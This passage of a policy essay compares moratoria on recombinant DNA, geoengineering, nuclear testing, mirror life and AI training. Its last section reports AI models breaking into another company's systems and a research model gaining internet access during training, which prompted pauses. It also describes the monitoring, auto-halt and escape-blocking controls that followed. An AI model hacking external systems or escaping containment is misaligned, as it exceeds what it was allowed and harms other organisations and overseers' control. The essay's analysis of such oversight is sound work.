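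Harvard's SCoPEx project aimed to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust some 20 kilometres up and measure how the particles behaved. The team planned a first balloon flight over northern Sweden in June 2021 to test the equipment without releasing any dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them. An advisory committee that Harvard had set up recommended waiting until the team had talked to people in Sweden, and the flight never took place. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

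No government banned either test. Both teams had accepted outside review, and the reviewers asked for consultation before the experiments went ahead. Neither review reached a final verdict, so later applicants learned that consultation mattered but not how much would be enough.

### Mexico, the non-use campaign and a failed resolution

In 2022 Luke Iseman, who later founded the American start-up Make Sunsets, launched two balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide from Baja California. He did not seek permission, and he had no instruments to check whether the balloons reached the stratosphere. After journalists reported the launches, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments on its territory, citing the lack of notice and consent and the CBD decision. The decision is not binding, but it gave officials a ready justification.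 Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions, moved its launches to the United States.

In 2022, a group of scholars had already proposed a more sweeping restriction, the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. They want governments to stop funding development of the technology, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents, and agree not to deploy it or support it in international bodies. Hundreds of academics have signed. The proposal has no end date or condition for ending, so it is a ban rather than a moratorium.

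The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presents a new legal argument for this position by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues. They argue that precaution under international law normally restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. For solar geoengineering, they say, only a programme large enough to impose those risks could provide the evidence, so the restraint has to be permanent. Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist in the group, says that no small test can show how full deployment would affect the climate and ecosystems.

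Cramer is right about that, which makes the Collingridge dilemma especially hard to escape here. But small tests can still show that a technique fails. Little carbon sank in the LOHAFEX test, which weakened the case for iron fertilization in that part of the ocean. The UN Environment Programme took a different view from the Amsterdam group in a May 2026 working paper. It found that solar geoengineering was not currently a viable response to climate change but presented continued research under coordinated oversight as prudent.

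Governments have been unable to agree even to study solar geoengineering together. At the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in early 2024, Switzerland proposed an expert group on the subject. African states and several other countries wanted the resolution to endorse precaution and non-use. Other governments rejected that language, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal. An earlier Swiss attempt had failed in 2019. Delegates on both sides seem to have feared that a supposedly neutral study would help their opponents.

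### British public money and private firms

The largest public programme of outdoor tests is now British. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder of high-risk research, is spending £56.8 million on its Exploring Climate Cooling programme. ARIA lists five outdoor experiments:

- one on thickening Arctic sea ice;
- two on how seawater spray changes the reflectivity of clouds;
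- one on the effect of electric charge on clouds;
- one that exposes milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and brings all of it back.

Each team has to assess the environmental effects and talk to local people before an oversight committee reviews the plan. According to ARIA, the committee's recommendation and the agency's decision are both public, and monitors will halt a test that has unexpected effects. The committee can only advise, but it may comment publicly and independently on ARIA's funding decisions, which makes its advice awkward to ignore.

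In December 2025 ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approving the sea-ice test, provided that ARIA confirmed it complied with the law and respected Indigenous rights, and that the team kept talking to local communities. ARIA (2025) replied by repeating that its chief executive would make the final decision. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (January'2026)* (2026) reports that the trials began in Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic, in January and will run over three winters. At about that time, ARIA had not completed assessments for any other outdoor experiment. Pumping seawater onto ice is also the least contentious experiment on the list, so little can be inferred from the committee's first approval about how it would treat a spray test over Britain.

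Private firms are moving faster. Stardust, a US-Israeli company, is developing reflective particles and wants to sell to governments (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* describes its latest round, of $60 million, as the largest venture investment yet in the field. The company had been quietly lobbying Congress, and it planned controlled airborne experiments for April 2026 and deployment by the end of the decade. It has raised a total of $75 million, about as much as ARIA's programme will cost, and does not have to tell the public how it spends the money.

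### Judging a proposal and blocking one

An institution's ability to stop experiments is separate from its ability to assess them. In April 2024, without notifying the public, scientists from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how the droplets might brighten clouds. The city halted the work and hired consultants, who found no measurable risk to health or the environment. The council still voted unanimously against letting it resume. The city had assessed the proposal competently but blocked it for other reasons, including the scientists' secrecy.

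Several American states have gone further. In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of substances meant to change the weather, the temperature or the intensity of sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. Much of the support came from people who believe that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals. Florida's law makes a violation a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. It also repealed the state's system for licensing weather modification, which leaves Florida less able to decide whether an experiment is worth allowing.

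The 2010 ocean framework, the stage gate and ARIA's committee are all ways to judge proposals. Supporters of the view that moratoria build lasting capacity would cite them, because they were created in response to calls for restraint and can be reused. But they have had few proposals to assess. After LOHAFEX, scientists ran no comparable iron experiment in the open ocean for more than a decade. Some blamed the rules, but LOHAFEX's disappointing result also gave funders a reason to lose interest, and nobody has separated the two effects.

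A stronger complaint from critics is that restraint stops only the people who ask permission. SPICE and SCoPEx submitted to review and never flew. The Haida company and Make Sunsets went ahead without asking for approval, and learned very little of scientific value. The pattern is real, but it rests on a handful of cases, and teams that ask can get approval, as the German ministry and ARIA's committee have shown.

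It is harder to argue that restraint caused the private activity. Make Sunsets needs no scientific results to sell credits, so a successful SCoPEx flight would probably not have put it out of business. Stardust's investors may have seen an opportunity because universities had withdrawn, but they could also cite a warmer planet as a reason to invest. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a summit in Reykjavik in October 2026 that drew more than 250 people to a subject most scientists once avoided. Joshua Elliott, whose programme organised it, attributed the revival of interest to the failure to limit warming and to Donald Trump's second election.

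Research described in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) found that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, worries more about states and companies that pursue the technology for strategic advantage while regulation lags behind. If she is right, procedures designed for university scientists do not cover the actors of most concern.

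### The five questions

The texts have lasted, and so have the regular meetings at which governments revise them, but the bodies that examine particular experiments have been short-lived. SPICE's panel and SCoPEx's committee each existed for only one project, and ARIA's committee depends on a programme that will end.

Large-scale deployment would be hard to hide from satellites, but a few balloons are easy to miss. The public learned about Haida Gwaii and the Mexican launches only months afterwards. Governments have barely monitored themselves. The Convention on Biological Diversity reports that only three countries answered in the first round when its secretariat asked what they had done to carry out the 2010 decision. The parties later noted in a decision that "very few" had replied. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, argues that engineered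 particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would require. Better tools would help inspectors as well as deployers, but the non-use campaign opposes testing them outdoors.

Responses to breaches have been quick at times but weak. Mexico acted within weeks of the news, but Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States. The EPA did not demand information from the company until April 2025, two years after those launches began.

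Trust looks poor, although nobody has measured it over time. Campaigners accuse researchers of recklessness, researchers accuse campaigners of obstruction, and holding a summit behind closed doors is unlikely to have reassured the campaigners. Governments may not trust scientists to settle disputes either. In two simulated negotiations described in ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), strategic competition and sovereignty mattered more to participants than climate concerns, and they often overlooked the scientific experts.

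These limits have carried over to new risks to some extent. The London parties began with iron fertilization and are now examining other marine techniques. In 2023 they judged that four of these could cause widespread, lasting or severe harm. In 2025 they voiced concern about the growing number of private projects and asked a working group to report in October 2026 on how the treaties apply. The stage gate had a wider influence, because some of the people behind it helped write a framework for responsible innovation that the British research council adopted in 2013 for all the engineering and physical science it funds. Researchers are expected to anticipate the consequences of their work and discuss them with the public, but the framework gives nobody the power to stop the research.

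## Comparing the cases: transfer to new risks and whether the danger was real

In all four cases something outlasted the restraint, but it was more often a text than a working body.

| Question | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Heritable genome editing | Geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did rules or bodies last? | Local committees still meet, but the national one closed in 2019 | The list of worrying outcomes lasted, while review bodies came and went | Laws lasted, but expert bodies disbanded | Treaty texts and meetings lasted, but panels for single projects did not |
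| Could anyone see a breach? | Partly, through self-reporting and suspicious rivals | Seldom, because reviews were confidential | Insiders could, but they kept quiet | Large-scale use yes, small tests often not |
| Did anyone answer breaches? | Usually, with lost grants at worst | Severely, but years late | With prison in China, a year later | Sometimes quickly, but weakly |
| Did trust grow? | Probably among scientists | It seems to have fallen | Probably not | It looks poor |
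| Did anyone use the result for a new risk? | Gene therapy and gene drives | Other pathogens | Little sign of it | Other marine techniques, and a British framework for research in general |

The last row shows more successes than a sceptic might expect, but most are transfers between similar risks, such as from one bird flu to another or from ocean iron fertilisation to other marine techniques. Camerer and Knez found a similar pattern among students, who carried a precedent from one game to the next only when the two looked alike. The British framework transferred to the least similar risks, although it does not give anyone the power to stop an activity.

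The row on trust is the least reliable. No one seems to have surveyed the same scientists about their trust in each other before and after a pause, so the entries rest on what participants said and how they behaved. A questionnaire at the start of the next pause would be an inexpensive way to get a baseline.

### What separates the cases

The recombinant DNA moratorium did best of the four cases, and it had nearly every advantage. Few laboratories could do the work, and most American ones depended on the same funder. Holding back delayed their research by only seven months. Anyone who broke the pause would have wanted to publish the result, and everyone knew the date of the meeting that would probably end it. Each of these five features can be present or absent, which allows 32 combinations. Four cases can cover at most four of those, so they cannot isolate a cause.

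The most useful comparison is between recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, because they had so much in common. NIH was the main American funder of both, few laboratories were involved at first, and researchers in both fields wanted to publish. A common funder and a small field are therefore not enough to produce a stable system. One difference is that the RAC and the local committees for recombinant DNA handled a steady stream of ordinary proposals, whereas the P3CO committee for gain-of-function research reviewed three projects in about five years. A committee that meets often builds up a record, and researchers learn what to expect from it. But gain-of-function research also faced COVID-19, which no committee could have prepared for.

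The number of actors and the visibility of breaches seem to matter more in the other two cases. Make Sunsets and the Haida company answered to no research funder, and a private fertility clinic does not have to publish anything. Neither field has a single body that could cut off most of the people able to act.

The conditions for ending a pause worked only where someone was responsible for deciding whether they had been met. The 2014 funding pause ended when the government adopted a policy, as promised. By contrast, nobody can certify the "broad societal consensus" required by the 2015 gene-editing summit or the "adequate scientific basis" required by the 2010 geoengineering decision. Those restraints have lasted partly because nobody knows how to lift them.

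### Whether the danger was real

Of the cases compared here, the moratorium on recombinant DNA left the most capacity for coordinated restraint, although the danger turned out to be slight. A moratorium can therefore build capacity even when the danger is not serious.

Researchers still disagree about how dangerous gain-of-function research is, and this has harmed the institutions that oversee it. A year without a laboratory-made pandemic does not settle the question for either side, and each new government review has had to start from the same disagreement.

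Heritable genome editing put identifiable children at risk and drew the harshest response. China imprisoned the scientist and then added a specific offence to its criminal code. The death of Jesse Gelsinger in a gene therapy trial also led to a burst of enforcement. Finnemore and Sikkink's account of norms would predict this, because the victims are easy to picture and the chain from act to injury is short. But a penalty for one act is harder to adapt than a committee, and the births in China left no standing body that could take on another technology.

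Nobody can find out how dangerous full-scale geoengineering would be without trying it at close to full scale. As a result, governments have so far produced declarations that they reaffirm every few years but continue to dispute.

Capacity therefore followed the institution more closely than the size of the danger. A third factor may be whether anyone could determine if the danger was real. Only the recombinant DNA scientists did so, and they found less danger than they had feared. As the evidence came in, the RAC could relax its rules, which made the committee easy to keep. Had the experiments shown a serious hazard, it would have had to refuse popular work for years and might not have survived the resentment. So the false alarm may have helped the system last, but also left it without practice in enforcing unpopular restrictions. This is a conjecture from a single case.

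The false alarm doesn't seem to have hurt the credibility of the people who raised it much either. Paul Berg and David Baltimore were still prominent enough in 2015 to help lead the debate on gene editing. In 1974 they had said openly that they were judging potential risks, and they had accepted limits on their own field. Both may have made them easier to forgive than an official who shuts down other people's work.

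### Nuclear test halts

The moratorium on nuclear testing provides a check from outside biology and climate research. It is the best-known case of rivals pausing, breaking the pause and then agreeing on something more lasting. But it was not a precaution against an unknown technology, since governments knew that the bombs worked and could measure the radioactive fallout.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. One examines an earlier attempt at restraint, the physicist Leo Szilard's effort to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. The effort achieved little directly, but it probably helped later censorship to develop and made physicists more aware of how others could use their work.

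The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva. They had no inspectors and no signed agreement. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume, though it would give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it did so on 1 September. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks, and at the end of October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever exploded. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year.

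A series that large takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been getting ready while it was still observing the halt. Cleobury identifies this as a general weakness of testing moratoria. A government can quietly build up its ability to test, then revoke its promise when it is ready. An observer who counted only breaches would have rated the halt a complete success until the day it ended.

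The collapse did not prevent a treaty. In August 1963 the same three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow, a dispute that had begun during the halt. Eisenhower had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959, so the negotiators of 1963 were completing earlier work, and the treaty's text seems to have come out of the halt. The motive for agreeing to it seems to have come from the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev the previous October. The public was also alarmed about fallout.

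The treaty moved nuclear testing underground more than it reduced it. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests after 1963, nearly all of them below ground.

Later halts had mixed results too. The Soviet Union stopped testing alone in 1985, failed to persuade the United States to join, and resumed in 1987. The halts that lasted came at the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. Cleobury credits test moratoria with preparing the way for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. But France broke its own moratorium in 1995 for a last series of tests, and China tested until July 1996, weeks before the treaty opened for signature.

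The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the United States to test "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. As of the end of 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1998. The monitoring network set up by the treaty's signatories operates even though the treaty is not in force, and detected all six North Korean tests.

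The evidence for lasting capacity is better here than the broken pause of 1961 suggests. Over several decades governments accumulated draft texts, detection methods and an expectation that a country that tested would have to explain itself, but they did so when it suited them. Hatz describes a similar contrast in the work of Boudreaux and colleagues. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear materials under international control, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. But both superpowers backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading.

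Support for a halt also depends on who proposes it. According to Cleobury, no country objects in principle to the American moratorium on destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, but some refuse to support it because it is American. He suggests that the five main nuclear powers jointly restate their halt on nuclear tests and add a promise not to be the first to resume.

### Restraint and oversight without a pause

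People have often left technologies alone without declaring a moratorium. Matthijs Maas's catalogue on Verfassungsblog includes a ban on firearms in Japan that lasted about 250 years and American plans for exotic nuclear delivery systems that officials dropped because of risk and treaty commitments. In England, people avoided building mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The sawmill case suggests that an expectation of enforcement can restrain people even when there is no rule.

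Maas also identifies conditions that made it easier for one country or organisation to give up a technology by itself, and none of them requires an earlier pause. It helped if development was long and uncertain and produced nothing profitable along the way, if a single institution controlled the work, or if the public disliked the idea.

Oversight can also develop without a moratorium. In a commentary for *Nature* some twenty years ago, the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed monitoring laboratories that buy ingredients for harmful biological agents. Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) recounts that this led companies that make custom DNA to form a consortium in 2009, which checks customers' orders against dangerous pathogens. The companies did not have to stop selling DNA first. Similarly, under NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), funders pledge to review biosafety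 before and after they award a grant.

These examples weaken the claim that fields need a pause to acquire rules. But the rules have taken longer to become mandatory. According to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), campaigners were still asking Congress to make screening mandatory in mid-2026, 17 years after the consortium began. The heads of major AI laboratories were among those who signed their open letter. Recombinant DNA researchers faced compulsory conditions on their grants two years after their own letter. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because NIH could impose conditions on scientists it funded, while no one had similar power over the companies.

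Gene drives cannot serve as a second example of what would have happened without the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, because the local committees that now assess laboratory work on gene drives were first set up to oversee recombinant DNA. Gene drive research itself had no general pause. Evans, Devaraj and colleagues (2025) describe how a committee of the US National Academies proposed in 2016 to divide the research into phases, from contained trials to field trials to monitoring after release, with a chance to stop at each step.

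Precautions against other risks also shaped the rules for recombinant DNA. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, points out that the NIH rules of 1976 drew on a system of biosafety levels that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had just introduced because of laboratory infections and worries about biological weapons. Part of what people credit to Asilomar therefore already existed.

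Church thinks pauses are unnecessary and harmful. He argues that the limits on recombinant DNA and embryonic stem cells both backfired because a lack of federal money encouraged start-ups to continue the work, and that only "the good guys" sign up for a moratorium. His argument fits stem cells better than recombinant DNA. NIH kept funding recombinant DNA research under its Guidelines, the prospect of selling insulin gave companies their own reason to do the work, and most companies followed the Guidelines voluntarily.

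### Asilomar as a borrowed model

Scientists have borrowed Asilomar's name more readily than its methods. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, held an AI conference there. According to *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026), the institute brought together people from industry, universities and civil society to develop the Asilomar AI principles. The organisers kept only the principles that at least 90% of the participants supported, which left 23. One was that development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

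The participants in 1975 were ending a pause. They had experiments waiting, and a funder was ready to make their conclusions conditions of its funding. The 2017 meeting had no pause to end and no funder ready to act on its conclusions. Its high threshold produced broad agreement, but on terms so general that every laboratory could carry on as before.

The anniversary meeting of February 2025 had the opposite problem of a low threshold and a great many subjects. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that participants did not debate gain-of-function research or human genome editing, the two biological fields in which restraint has been most contentious, although the organisers had explicitly raised gain-of-function research. The meeting was more productive on mirror life.

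### Mirror life as a test

Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in known life. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, but Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

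It is a good test of transfer because the technology is new, the danger is uncertain and the people involved know the history. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, warned that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria and that viruses and many other predators could not attack them. The bacteria might then spread through many ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants. The 38 signatories, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, asked that:

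- nobody be permitted to do research with the goal of creating them, and funders refuse to pay for it;
- governments and scientists prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins;
- officials consider monitoring purchases of the components of mirror DNA;
- work on individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs, continue without new restrictions.

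The restraint should last unless "compelling evidence" emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This reverses the burden of proof in the Berg letter, which asked scientists to wait only until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. Researchers can gather some of the evidence safely by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, so they avoid the worst form of the Collingridge dilemma.

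#### How the alarm began

The way scientists discovered the danger of mirror life gives little reason to hope that past pauses leave institutions watching for new risks. Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that natural life could not attack mirror organisms, but hardly anyone pursued the point. In 2019, about thirty biologists and ethicists met to suggest ideas to the US National Science Foundation and recommended funding work towards mirror bacteria. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalls in Ornes's account that there was "not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room". Asilomar had a similar gap in expertise in 1975, which specialists had to fill at Falmouth two years later.

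The charity Open Philanthropy then paid Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biological risks including mirror life. Esvelt took his concerns to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in February 2022, and a growing group spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove them. This account includes no committee created by an earlier pause.

People carried over the experience instead. Esvelt had helped invent gene drives and then urged caution about using them. Relman had sat on the NSABB during the dispute over altered bird flu. Tom Inglesby, another signatory, had estimated the risk of gain-of-function research with Marc Lipsitch. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* lists the institute's earlier studies of how to govern synthetic genomes, DNA orders and gene drives. This capacity is real but fragile because it depends on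 a few people staying in the field and on someone paying them.

#### What the campaign borrowed

The signatories borrowed the idea of a collective warning and a follow-up meeting from 1974 and 1975, and improved on the sequence by briefing governments and funders before they published. They cited the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that did not come from a pause, as a model of governance. At Asilomar in 2025, they helped draft an appeal against creating mirror life, which 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed by April, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

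Others have also studied the failures. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a workshop that October at which more than 125 participants considered the lessons of Asilomar, the Cambridge ordinances and the gain-of-function disputes. A workshop programme from CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, includes a session on how those disputes affected public trust.

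The clearest example of a rule transferring to a new risk is the American policy of July 2026 on high-risk research. It bars federal money for research with certain outcomes, including the creation of mirror-image organisms. Officials used rules that grew out of the gain-of-function pauses to address a danger that most biologists had not heard of two years earlier. Like other such rules, the policy binds only people who take federal money.

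Elsewhere there has been more advice than law. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Several American funders, including the Sloan Foundation, have said they will not support such work. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Germany's central committee on biological safety independently examined the warning and supported its main findings. An American and a Chinese arms control organisation have jointly called for national and international rules, although their governments agree on little.

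The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has also convened an international group to propose policies. Two of the four co-chairs named in Carnegie's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the original warning. Their knowledge will help, but sceptical scientists may find it harder to see the group as neutral.

#### Restraint that costs almost nothing

Scientists writing in Think Global Health say that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. But nobody was able to make a mirror bacterium, and the signatories argue that chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. This compliance is even weaker evidence of restraint than the seven-month pause of 1974, when scientists gave up experiments they could have done immediately.

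The mirror ribosome will be a harder test of restraint. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who led the list of signatories, would stop there because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly simple, and others would stop there too. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to develop mirror ribosomes for medicine and thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science. By Maas's conditions, mirror life is easy to give up while it remains distant, but harder if an intermediate step is profitable. No single institution controls the field, either.

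Evans and colleagues, two of whom signed the warning, complain that it does not specify which preparatory research is acceptable. Scientists could read it as allowing everything up to the last step or as forbidding much of biochemistry. Evans and colleagues propose five possible stopping points, from a non-mirror artificial ribosome to mirror bacteria that cannot live outside tightly controlled conditions. For now they favour the mirror ribosome as a possible limit, since it would be obvious if somebody made one.

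Their model of a clear limit is the line between treating a patient's own cells and making genetic changes that descendants inherit. They write that this line has held for fifty years, but that overlooks the gene-edited babies born in 2018. Still, the line was clear enough that nobody could deny that He Jiankui, who edited the embryos, had crossed it. By contrast, they consider the line between "serious" and less serious diseases too vague to stop anyone.

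Some scientists doubt that the danger is real. Andrew Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told *Scientific American* ("Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn") that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" in nature. If he is right, we may never know for certain, because the restraint prevents the decisive experiment. That protects the people who raised the alarm from being proved wrong, but it also keeps them from relaxing the rules as the recombinant DNA scientists did, unless experiments on mirror molecules provide enough evidence.

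## AI pauses from 2023 to 2026 and what they left in place

Mirror-life researchers gave up work that none of them could yet complete. AI developers would give up more, because they would have to stop training systems that they know how to build and expect to sell. Until the summer of 2026, they only discussed stopping. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have each halted or postponed part of their work twice.

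| Developer | When | What stopped | Length | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Its models broke into another company's systems |
| Anthropic | Summer 2026 | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
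| Anthropic | Announced 30 November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | No incident |

The two rival companies showed restraint at roughly the same time, but neither seems to have made its halts depend on what the other did, so their restraint was not yet coordinated.

### Talk of a pause, 2023 to July 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed it. No leading developer paused. According to Gizmodo, the letter led to no firm policy for a pause, and Musk launched a competing AI company a few months later.

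Unlike the scientists who signed the Berg letter of 1974, most people who signed the 2023 AI pause letter had no work of their own to halt, and the companies that did have such work had no common funder. The letter started a public argument but created no rules or institutions.

Anthropic's chief executive later defended the decision to carry on, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about safety research, which needs something to study, but it is less convincing about institutions. Companies could have used six months to agree on how to verify a pause, and weak models would have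 been enough to practise on.

Anthropic raised the idea again on 4 June 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and promised to help build the necessary systems without specifying how. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

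By mid-July, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulation, but nobody had yet stopped training any models. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role.

### The summer halts

The first halt followed an accident during an internal test, in which several OpenAI models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

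About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. One of the two incidents that led to the pause occurred during a security test by a British government institute. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review what had gone wrong, and OpenAI also brought in Redwood Research, another outside group (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

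These reviewers examined the accidents, but there is no public sign that any outsider confirmed that training had stopped or decided when it could restart. Anthropic also seems to have told the public about its pause only afterwards, and a pause cannot make rivals expect more restraint if they don't know about it.

The halts did leave some working safeguards in place. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts by a model to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

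OpenAI and Anthropic had each just had an embarrassing accident, which is enough to explain why they paused. Some people in the industry credited "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. The letter probably made a pause easier to announce, but the two pauses did not create the shared mechanism it asked for.

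Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought companies had still not used the time to put serious preventative controls in place.

### Three steps and a day of agreement

Amodei's essay, published on the weekend of 12 September, argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a more capable group of misbehaving models might do. He defined pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirming that they have done so, which does not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

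His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives a team from an outside body such as METR continuing access like that of an employee, so that the team can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law stands in the way.
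3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

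Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI had agreed that development should slow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. He added that the company did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules to act on safety.

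The agreement covered a direction, but nobody named a rate of progress, a date, or a way to tell whether a rival was going too fast. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors also discourage them from slowing down. AI stocks fell in the days after the essay, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

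Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay was a sacrifice, though Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at about the same time.

### OpenAI stops again

On 20 September OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. The company described the pause and what followed in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

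Frontier training at OpenAI now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30 minutes in the August rules, because it excludes any time before the order is given. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must now pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

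These two halts are the closest AI has come to a direct test of whether one pause makes the next easier. The second covered more of OpenAI's work than the first, although its trigger sounds milder than the break-in at another company that prompted the first. One explanation is that managers had learned in August that they could stop and restart without disaster, and that they now had people watching for trouble. But the company was also under far more scrutiny by late September, and a second serious accident would have been very hard to explain. The recurrence is also evidence that whatever OpenAI fixed during the August pause was not enough.

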